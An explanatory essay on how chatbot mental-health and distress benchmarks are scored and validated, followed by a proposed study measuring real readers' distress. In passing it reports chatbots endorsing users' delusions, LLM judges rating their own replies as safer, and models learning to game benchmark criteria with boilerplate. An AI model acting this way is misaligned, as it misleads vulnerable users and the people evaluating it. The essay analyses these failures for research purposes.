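*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, in which a language model plays users with vulnerabilities such as depression, mania or psychosis. This model tries to draw harmful replies from nine chatbots over up to ten turns. Another model then rates the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

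To check these ratings, 27 doctors answered the question "How safe or unsafe is the chatbot's response from a mental health perspective?" for a sample of exchanges. Their answers correlated at .49 with the model's ratings and .41 with one another's. Weilnhammer and colleagues subtracted each doctor's average rating first, so the correlations show whether the doctors and the model ordered the exchanges similarly, but not whether the model's ratings were too high or too low overall.

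"Clinically validated" also covers a wide range of expertise. Ten of the 27 doctors disclosed a specialty, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, separately rated a third of the 810 conversations. His ratings agreed fairly well with the model's (.73), but he had also helped design the test.

The doctors' question is about safety, which can differ sharply from distress. Weilnhammer and colleagues worry most about replies that seem supportive but reinforce the user's problem, for example by endorsing a delusion or encouraging dependence on the chatbot. Such a reply could lower a user's distress in the short term and still deserve a danger rating of 10.

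In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated equally distressed users with and without a delusional belief, such as that self-harm serves a spiritual purpose. In the conversations with delusions, 73% to 81% of the emotionally validating replies from open-source models also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. A rater who judged only the warmth of these replies would have missed this.

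A language model supplied the labels here too. Two of the paper's authors and three computer science graduate students checked the labels. They agreed well with the model about safety, such as whether a reply directed the user towards help (.72 to .82), but much less about empathy, such as whether it validated or dismissed the user's emotions (.31 to .55).

Similarly, the clinicians in *DistressBench* gave the same verdict on 90% of criteria about crisis resources, but on only 80% of those about compassion and 75% of those about recognising distress. They disagreed partly because the instructions didn't specify whether a reply must name the user's distress or could act on it without naming it. Raters seem to agree least about the qualities that probably most affect how a user feels.

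| Benchmark or tool | What the rater judges | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Whether a comment is rude or likely to make people leave | Mostly other people's labels |
| DistressBench | Whether a reply meets clinicians' criteria | Three clinicians' verdicts on the same criteria |
| SIM-VAIL | How risky a chatbot's behaviour is | Ratings by 27 doctors and one of the authors |
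| Lost in Delusion | Whether a reply confirms a delusion, enables harm or directs the user to help | Labels from five annotators |

None of these comparisons used the feelings of people who received the replies. The three clinical benchmarks couldn't have, because their users were imaginary.

The same reply can get opposite scores depending on the question used to score it. In Rein and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a content filter. The filter blocked 34% of attempts at conversations in which a user's agitation was escalating, but under 1% of those about planning a suicide. *DistressBench* gives an empty reply zero, while a benchmark that counts every refusal as safe would give it full marks. Neither score measures how an agitated person feels when a chatbot doesn't answer.

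### Errors that change a ranking

Suppose a benchmark does ask raters to predict distress on a scale from 0 to 100, and researchers later measure how much distress the replies cause. Model 1 openly insults users in 10% of its replies. Model 2 never insults anyone but is condescending in 20% of its replies. The raters correctly predict that both models' other replies will upset nobody. Each model's score is its average distress per reply.

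| | Share of replies | Predicted distress | Measured distress | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (insults) | 10% | 80 | 30 | 8 | 3 |
| Model 2 (condescension) | 20% | 30 | 40 | 6 | 8 |

The benchmark ranks Model 2 as gentler, although Model 2 causes more than twice as much distress. People who predicted women's reactions to hostile and patronising sexism may have made the same kind of mistake.

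How far the predicted gap between two models is from the true gap depends on the raters' error for each type of reply:

error in gap = Σ (share in Model 1 − share in Model 2) × (predicted − measured distress)

Insults contribute 0.10 × 50 = 5 points, and condescension contributes −0.20 × −10 = 2 points. Together they turn a true gap of −5 into a predicted gap of +2.

The models' ranking would stay the same if raters doubled every prediction or added the same amount to each one, including those for harmless replies. If they added 20 points only to upsetting replies, Model 1's score would rise by 2 points and Model 2's by 4, which could reverse a close ranking.

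Even an error that preserves the ranking, like Forecaster A's, matters when a benchmark has a pass mark. Rein and colleagues found a nearly uniform shift when they rescored all 25 models with three different judges. The new judges were stricter and lowered scores by 4.5 percentage points on average, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The median score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%, so with a pass mark of 70%, most models would pass with the original judges and most would fail with the new ones.

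Jigsaw retrained its Perspective model without documenting each update, and the scores changed unevenly. When researchers rescored an existing set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer were labelled toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The update also changed the ranking of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks.

Many of Perspective's known errors depend on the type of text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. A chatbot that insulted people in Hindi would therefore have looked far safer than one that did so in English. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The AI Incident Database quotes a study of American news that found Perspective misleading for comparing mostly civil sources, such as when one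 of them used sarcasm to be uncivil.

A benchmark can also favour a style of reply. Longer replies scored higher in *DistressBench*, and the top model typically wrote 747 words, while the median for all models was 320. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the top model fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because useful content such as crisis numbers and safety plans makes a reply longer. But somebody in a crisis may not want to read 747 words, and nobody measured whether the extra length helped.

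Judges can favour particular models too. In one of Weilnhammer and colleagues' checks, four language models gave their own replies lower risk ratings than other judges did. The main judge for whole conversations, Claude Opus 4.5, wasn't one of the nine chatbots tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, also made by Anthropic, was rated safest, with an average score of 1.02 out of 10. When OpenAI's GPT-5 played the users and judged the replies instead, Sonnet's average rose to 1.9.

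Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that favouritism doesn't explain Sonnet's lead, because the next best chatbot had scored 3.02. That comparison is weak, since the 3.02 came from the original judge and users. Their better evidence is that GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, showed no general leniency towards OpenAI's chatbots when it rescored all the conversations.

### Average raters and rare disasters

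An average over raters can hide the few people a reply would hurt, as in the 1,000-reader example, and a majority vote would leave them out altogether. The choice of raters therefore matters. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A benchmark with few raters from these groups would probably underestimate how many people in them a comment bothers. Adjusting toxicity classifiers to individual participants improved accuracy by 86% on average, so much of the disagreement was predictable.

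A lower threshold gives a minority of annotators more influence. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid text with a toxicity score of 0.3 or higher, a threshold meant to catch anything that three in ten annotators would call toxic. A majority rule would have left much of that text visible.

Averaging over replies can also hide rare, severe distress. Suppose one chatbot causes distress of 10 in every tenth reply, and another causes no distress except in one reply in 10,000, when it reaches 100. Their averages are 1 and 0.01, so the second chatbot looks a hundred times better. But if each sends a million replies a day, the first causes mild distress 100,000 times and the second causes extreme distress 100 times. Many people would consider the second worse, especially if some of those 100 people were in danger. Weilnhammer and colleagues also argue that even a modest risk per conversation matters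 when millions of people talk to chatbots about their troubles.

Benchmarks are also too small to find such failures by chance. A test with 718 ordinary conversations and one reply in each would miss a one-in-10,000 failure 93% of the time. *DistressBench* and SIM-VAIL make failures easier to find by testing only risky situations, and SIM-VAIL's simulated users also try to provoke them. As a result, neither benchmark can show how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

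*DistressBench* also counts every conversation equally, regardless of severity. Its weights only rank the criteria within a conversation. Missing the most important criterion for a lonely user can therefore lower a model's score as much as missing it for someone who is about to attempt suicide.

### Training on the labels

Errors in a label do more damage when developers also train models on it. Suppose the developer of Model 1 trains it to lower its predicted distress score, and it learns to replace every insult with a condescending remark. The benchmark would record a large improvement because the predicted score falls from 8 to 3, even though measured distress rises from 3 to 4.

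Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. Perspective wrongly flags a disproportionate amount of African-American English and LGBTQ+ content, so filtering with it removes more of this text and can leave models worse at understanding the people who write it. If researchers then use Perspective to grade the finished model, they can't detect the filter's mistakes from the grade, because Perspective makes the same mistakes when grading.

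Rein and colleagues try to limit this problem by keeping half of their conversations private and not licensing the benchmark as training data. They warn that training a model directly on the criteria would make its score less informative. A model could learn to include a crisis number and a disclaimer in every reply without getting better at calming people.

### The case for predicting distress anyway

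Some content is wrong whether or not it upsets anyone. The volunteers who heard a stranger use a racial slur reported no extra distress, but few people would conclude that a chatbot may use slurs. A benchmark can reasonably penalise slurs under a rule that doesn't depend on readers' feelings. Calling the result a distress score would be a mistake, because developers might then use it to decide which of two permitted replies is kinder.

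A stronger argument for expert judgement is that some dangers can't be tested ethically. Researchers can't randomly assign suicidal people to receive replies they expect to be harmful. Weilnhammer and colleagues defend simulated users partly for this reason, and they are right about the most dangerous replies. Psychiatrists already have reasons to avoid endorsing a delusion, and it would be wrong to ignore those reasons until a chatbot had harmed enough people to provide statistical evidence.

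Expert labels can still be inaccurate. The 27 doctors agreed only moderately about which replies were unsafe, and the clinicians in *DistressBench* hardly agreed about which ones to send. Even clear criteria can be controversial. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models pairs of replies without revealing the criteria. Each pair contained the model's own reply, which had failed a criterion, and a clinician's reply that met it. The models usually preferred their own replies, even when they could tell which reply met the criterion after seeing the criterion. For criteria about crisis resources, the models argued in 39% of their explanations that leaving the resource out was right.

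The clinicians' expertise is a better reason to trust their judgments about suicide risk than their predictions about milder replies, such as a list of faults in a cover letter. Researchers could test those milder replies on volunteers without much danger.

Caution can also justify blocking replies that are probably harmless. Let p be the probability that a reply would do harm, M the cost of letting a harmful reply through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting the reply through has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is therefore better when:

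p > B / (B + M)

If letting a harmful reply through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a developer should block any reply with more than a 10% chance of doing harm. This is the right policy even though about nine in ten of the replies just above that limit would have been harmless.

This is a reason to set a strict limit, not to exaggerate forecasts. If raters inflate a 5% risk to 15% to be safe, the same limit will block replies that even a cautious developer should allow, and the applicant may never get the criticism she asked for. Caution also doesn't help with harms that raters underestimate. In the two-model example, a strict limit of 25 on predicted distress would block both the condescending replies and the insults. A limit of 35 would block only the insults and let through the condescending replies, which are more upsetting.

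## Checking predicted distress against measured outcomes

Researchers could test a benchmark's distress labels by showing some of its replies to people and measuring how they feel. Psychologists already do each part of such a study, so it would need no new methods.

### Running the study

The researchers remove any replies that would be unethical to show people, then pick 400 of the rest at random. If they chose the most interesting replies by hand, the results might not apply to the others.

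Annotators and models read each reply in its conversation and forecast, from 0 to 100, how distressed readers will be on average just after reading it, a day later and a week later. They also forecast how distressed the same people would be if they hadn't read it. The researchers settle the models' prompts before they measure anyone's feelings, because otherwise they could keep changing the prompts until the forecasts happened to fit the measurements.

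Other people in the user's situation should then read the replies, because someone who only imagines being the user is partly predicting how they would feel. For replies to rejected applicants, the researchers could recruit people who were turned down by an employer in the past month. Each participant rates their distress and writes a few sentences about the rejection. A computer then randomly assigns them either one of the 400 replies or a few minutes' wait with no reply. Everyone rates their distress again immediately afterwards, the next day and a week later. Criticism of someone else's cover letter would probably hurt less than criticism of one's own, so the study works best with replies that don't depend on details specific to the original user.

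The control group, which gets no reply, must answer the same questions as the readers, because the questions themselves can upset people. Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues had 337 people complete questionnaires about anxiety and depression as well as neutral ones (*Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*). Distress was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the mental health questions. That hardly matters to the participants, but it is as large as some of the effects this study would look for.

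The average impact is the readers' average distress minus the control group's. The researchers can then report each forecaster's bias and the correlation between its forecasts and measured distress across the 400 replies. They should also report how widely distress varied in each group, since opposite reactions can cancel out in an average.

### How many readers the study needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on d, the effect in standard deviations:

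n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power). An effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group and an effect of 0.1 about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive a more general version of the formula in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*.

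The study would have 3,200 participants if four people read each of the 400 replies and the control group were the same size, roughly enough to detect an average effect of 0.1. Paing and colleagues paid £1.50 for a survey that typically took eight and a half minutes. At that rate, 3,200 people would cost £4,800, plus platform fees and payments for the follow-ups.

Four readers per reply are too few to rank the replies, however. Suppose that distress varies between readers of the same reply with a standard deviation of 20, and that the replies' true averages have a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between a reply's true average and the average of m readers is then:

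√(5² / (5² + 20²/m))

Even a perfect forecaster would appear to have a correlation of only .45 in a study with four readers, and .85 in one with 40. Researchers can correct for this in the smaller study by dividing each forecaster's correlation by .45. An observed correlation of .27 would then imply a true one of about .60, with a margin of error of about .20.

It takes even more people to detect whether replies hurt one kind of reader more than another. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the reason. Suppose that the replies raise distress by 5 points in applicants who blame themselves and by 3 points in applicants who blame the employer, and that half the participants are of each kind. The average effect is 4 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 2. If N people take part and their distress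 has a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are:

average effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

interaction: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction is half as large as the average effect, and its standard error is twice as large because the estimate compares four small groups instead of two big ones. The researchers therefore need 4² = 16 times as many people to make the standard error four times smaller. The table assumes a standard deviation of 20.

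| What the researchers want to detect | Size in points | Total participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 4 | 785 |
| Average effect | 2 | 3,140 |
| Interaction, when the average effect is 4 | 2 | 12,560 |

With only 785 people, the study would have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it did find a significant interaction, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large. The factor of 16 depends on how large the interaction is relative to the average effect. If the replies hurt only the applicants who blame themselves, the interaction would be twice the average effect, and detecting it would take no more people than detecting the average effect.

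A study can fail to detect harm even when replies cause it. To test whether any effect is negligible, researchers can decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, then test whether the true effect is within those limits. Paing and colleagues set limits of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. In their second experiment, with 871 people, the effect of questions about trauma symptoms on distress was within those limits. With limits of 0.1 standard deviations, a study would need about 1,710 people per group to have 80% power if the true effect were zero.

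### Correcting thousands of predictions

Measuring reactions to every reply in a large benchmark would be too expensive. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to correct a large number of predictions with a small number of measurements:

corrected mean = mean of all predictions + mean of (measured − predicted) in the checked sample

Suppose a model predicts an average distress of 42 for 10,000 replies. Researchers measure the actual distress for 400 of them and find an average of 25, where the model predicted 41. These predictions are 16 points too high on average, so the corrected mean for all the replies is 42 + (25 − 41) = 26. If the control group's average distress is 20, the replies raise distress by about 6 points.

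The model predicted slightly less distress for the 25 checked replies than for the whole set. This suggests that the random sample happened to be a little mild, so an estimate based only on those 25 would probably be too low. The formula adjusts for that. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, and it is much older than language models.

The correction works however biased the predictions are, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions it depends on. The checked replies must be a random sample of all the replies, the model must not have trained on the data used for the correction, and the researchers must have the information needed to make a prediction for every reply. If they checked only gentle replies, and the predictions for those were 5 points too high, they would also subtract 5 points from the predictions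 for harsh replies, which might be 30 points too high. They can check harsh replies less often than gentle ones, as long as every reply has a known, nonzero chance of selection and they weight the results accordingly.

This method corrects an average, not the individual predictions. Subtracting 16 from every forecast leaves their order unchanged, so Forecaster B would still recommend the most distressing draft. Comparing two chatbots also requires a separate correction for each. In the earlier example of insults and condescension, the predicted scores were 8 and 6, but the measured scores were 3 and 8. A single correction based on both chatbots would lower the predictions to 6.5 and 4.5, which still makes the more distressing chatbot look gentler.

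### When predictions add little

The margin of error of the corrected mean, for a 95% confidence interval, is:

1.96 × √(variance of (measured − predicted)/n + variance of predictions/N)

Here n is the number of checked replies and N is the number with predictions. With four readers per reply, the measured averages in the study would have a standard deviation of about 11. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of .27 with the measurements, the corrected mean is 26 ± 1.6. Averaging the 400 measurements alone gives 25 ± 1.1, which is more precise.

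*PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by giving the predictions less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the weight would be about 0.19 and the estimate would be 25.2, with a margin of error only about 4% smaller than without predictions. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, when there are many more predictions than measurements, the share of measurements researchers can do without is roughly the square of the correlation. That share is about 7% for a correlation of .27 and half for .71. Having more readers per reply would raise the correlation by making the measurements less noisy.

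Even weighted predictions can make an estimate worse, because researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few measurements. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, predictions help only if their correlation with the measurements is above 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is .05 with 400 checked replies and .35 with ten.

Adding model predictions to human data has so far improved precision only slightly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 decisions predicted by a language model to 10,000 human ones. The predictions improved precision by no more than 1,275 additional human decisions would have.

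### Other ways to use simulated readers

Some researchers show that a model's answers resemble people's in one experiment, then use the model alone in similar experiments. Hullman and colleagues argue that the resemblance doesn't justify using the model alone, because even small errors can bias a result if they are related to what the researchers are comparing. They cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis that treated them as correct was biased by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

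Researchers could also use simulated readers to decide what to test on people, such as which of 20 versions of a survey question. But in one large replication project that Hullman and colleagues cite, models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so many promising simulated results would be false alarms. If researchers also used simulated readers to choose which replies people read, the checked replies would no longer be a random sample.

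Researchers can also use the checked replies to learn how a model's errors vary. For example, they might fit a straight line:

measured distress = a + b × predicted distress

They would then apply the line to the model's other predictions. If b is 0.5, this halves the predicted differences between replies, which is roughly the correction needed for GPT-4's exaggerated effects. But the method requires enough measurements to estimate the line reliably, and Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who have that many may not need the model.

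### Would the study harm its participants?

Most participants seem to tolerate distressing research well, though ethics committees may object to a study that could upset people. Yeater, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards*, had 504 undergraduates complete either surveys about trauma and sex or tests of cognitive ability. Those who took the surveys reported slightly more negative emotion but also more positive emotion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *'Sensitive'-Topics Research*, fewer than 4% of participants reported negative emotions above the midpoint of the scale, and most found the surveys less distressing than losing a $20 bill.

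The comparison with losing $20 may make the students' distress seem milder than it was. Most of them presumably had to imagine losing the money, so they were comparing what they had felt with what they expected to feel, and people tend to overestimate how bad such events will feel.

*Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 73,959 participants in 70 samples and found that taking part in trauma research caused some immediate distress, but not extreme distress. People with a history of trauma or with post-traumatic stress disorder were more distressed, especially in interviews, but generally did not regret taking part. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis with less favourable results, in which about 25% of adults reported distressing effects, with an interquartile range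 of 4% to 50%.

Experiments with traumatic films are closer to reading something hurtful than answering questions about one's past is, because the films expose people to new material. *No more than discomfort* (2021) reports that participants generally felt low to moderate negative emotions and found the experience no worse than everyday stressors. The film in *Differential Effects of Poor Recall and Memory Disjointedness on Trauma Symptoms* had a much stronger effect. The 60 people who watched it rated their distress at 70 on average and recorded an average of five unwanted memories of it over the next week. The 30 who watched a neutral film gave an average distress rating of 1. *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity* reports that symptoms after traumatic films usually decline within a week.

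If volunteers can cope with these films, most could probably cope with a condescending remark about a job application. But a film about strangers doesn't criticise the viewer, so researchers should start with a small group and the mildest replies.

### Replies and readers to leave out

Researchers should exclude replies that encourage suicide or self-harm, endorse a delusion or give dangerous advice, because the harm might be permanent. Among other replies, they could choose the mildest that are sufficient for the research instead of the most distressing available, as *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory* suggests for films. They should exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic. They should also exclude children, since researchers don't need them to study rejected job applicants.

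Screening can't identify everyone at risk. The University of St Andrews' *Trauma-informed research and distress* notes that even a scent or a piece of music can trigger distress. Participants therefore need a warning that they may read something unkind, the freedom to stop, and someone to contact afterwards. *The Prospective Influence of Trait Alexithymia on Intrusive Memories* used all these precautions when showing people violent film clips. Because a warning can itself affect people's feelings, the control group should receive it too. At the end, the researchers should explain that a computer picked each reply at random, not as a judgement of the person who read it.

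These precautions limit what the study can show. People who are easily hurt may not sign up, so the average impact on real users could be larger than the study finds. Excluding replies also makes the benchmark's overall average uncertain. If the researchers remove 500 of the 10,000 replies and the corrected average for the other 9,500 is 26, the average for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 24.7, if the excluded replies would cause no distress, to 29.7, if they would all cause the maximum of 100.

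### Misleading reports, dropout and delayed harm

Participants who read an unkind reply may guess the study's purpose and report the distress they think the researchers expect. Others may be too proud to admit that a chatbot hurt them. Random assignment doesn't remove either bias, because the control group has no reply to react to. Researchers could reduce the first bias by asking about several emotions, including pleasant ones, and by not revealing which replies they expect to upset people.

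Dropout could hide the worst reactions. UNSW's *Managing Participant Wellbeing* (2023) advises researchers to end a session immediately if a participant becomes distressed. This protects the participant but may leave the most important rating out of the data. Suppose a model's replies raise distress by 40 points in 5% of readers and have no effect on the rest. The true average impact is 2 points, but if everyone in that 5% leaves before rating their feelings, the measured impact will be zero.

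Prediction-powered inference can't correct for ratings that are missing because of how people felt. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of a missing measurement depends on its value, every method they tested was biased, including a plain average of the available data. The best remedy is to collect the missing ratings, for example by asking people who leave early to answer a single question about how they feel. Researchers should also report how many people left each group, since a higher dropout rate among readers would itself be a sign of harm.

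Some harm may appear only later. According to *Low emotional response to traumatic footage*, film studies usually measure viewers' mood before and after the film, then have them keep a diary of unwanted memories for a week. Rejected applicants could keep a similar diary of how often they thought about the reply and whether it put them off applying elsewhere. The researchers would need to follow up nearly everyone, because a few people may account for much of the harm. In the experiment with 60 viewers, the number of unwanted memories averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 7, so some people must have had far more than others.

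A study with 1,600 readers is also too small to rule out rare, severe harm. Even if none of them had a severe reaction, the 95% upper limit for the true rate would be about 3 divided by 1,600, or one in 530. At that rate, a chatbot sending similar replies to a million people would cause nearly 1,900 severe reactions.
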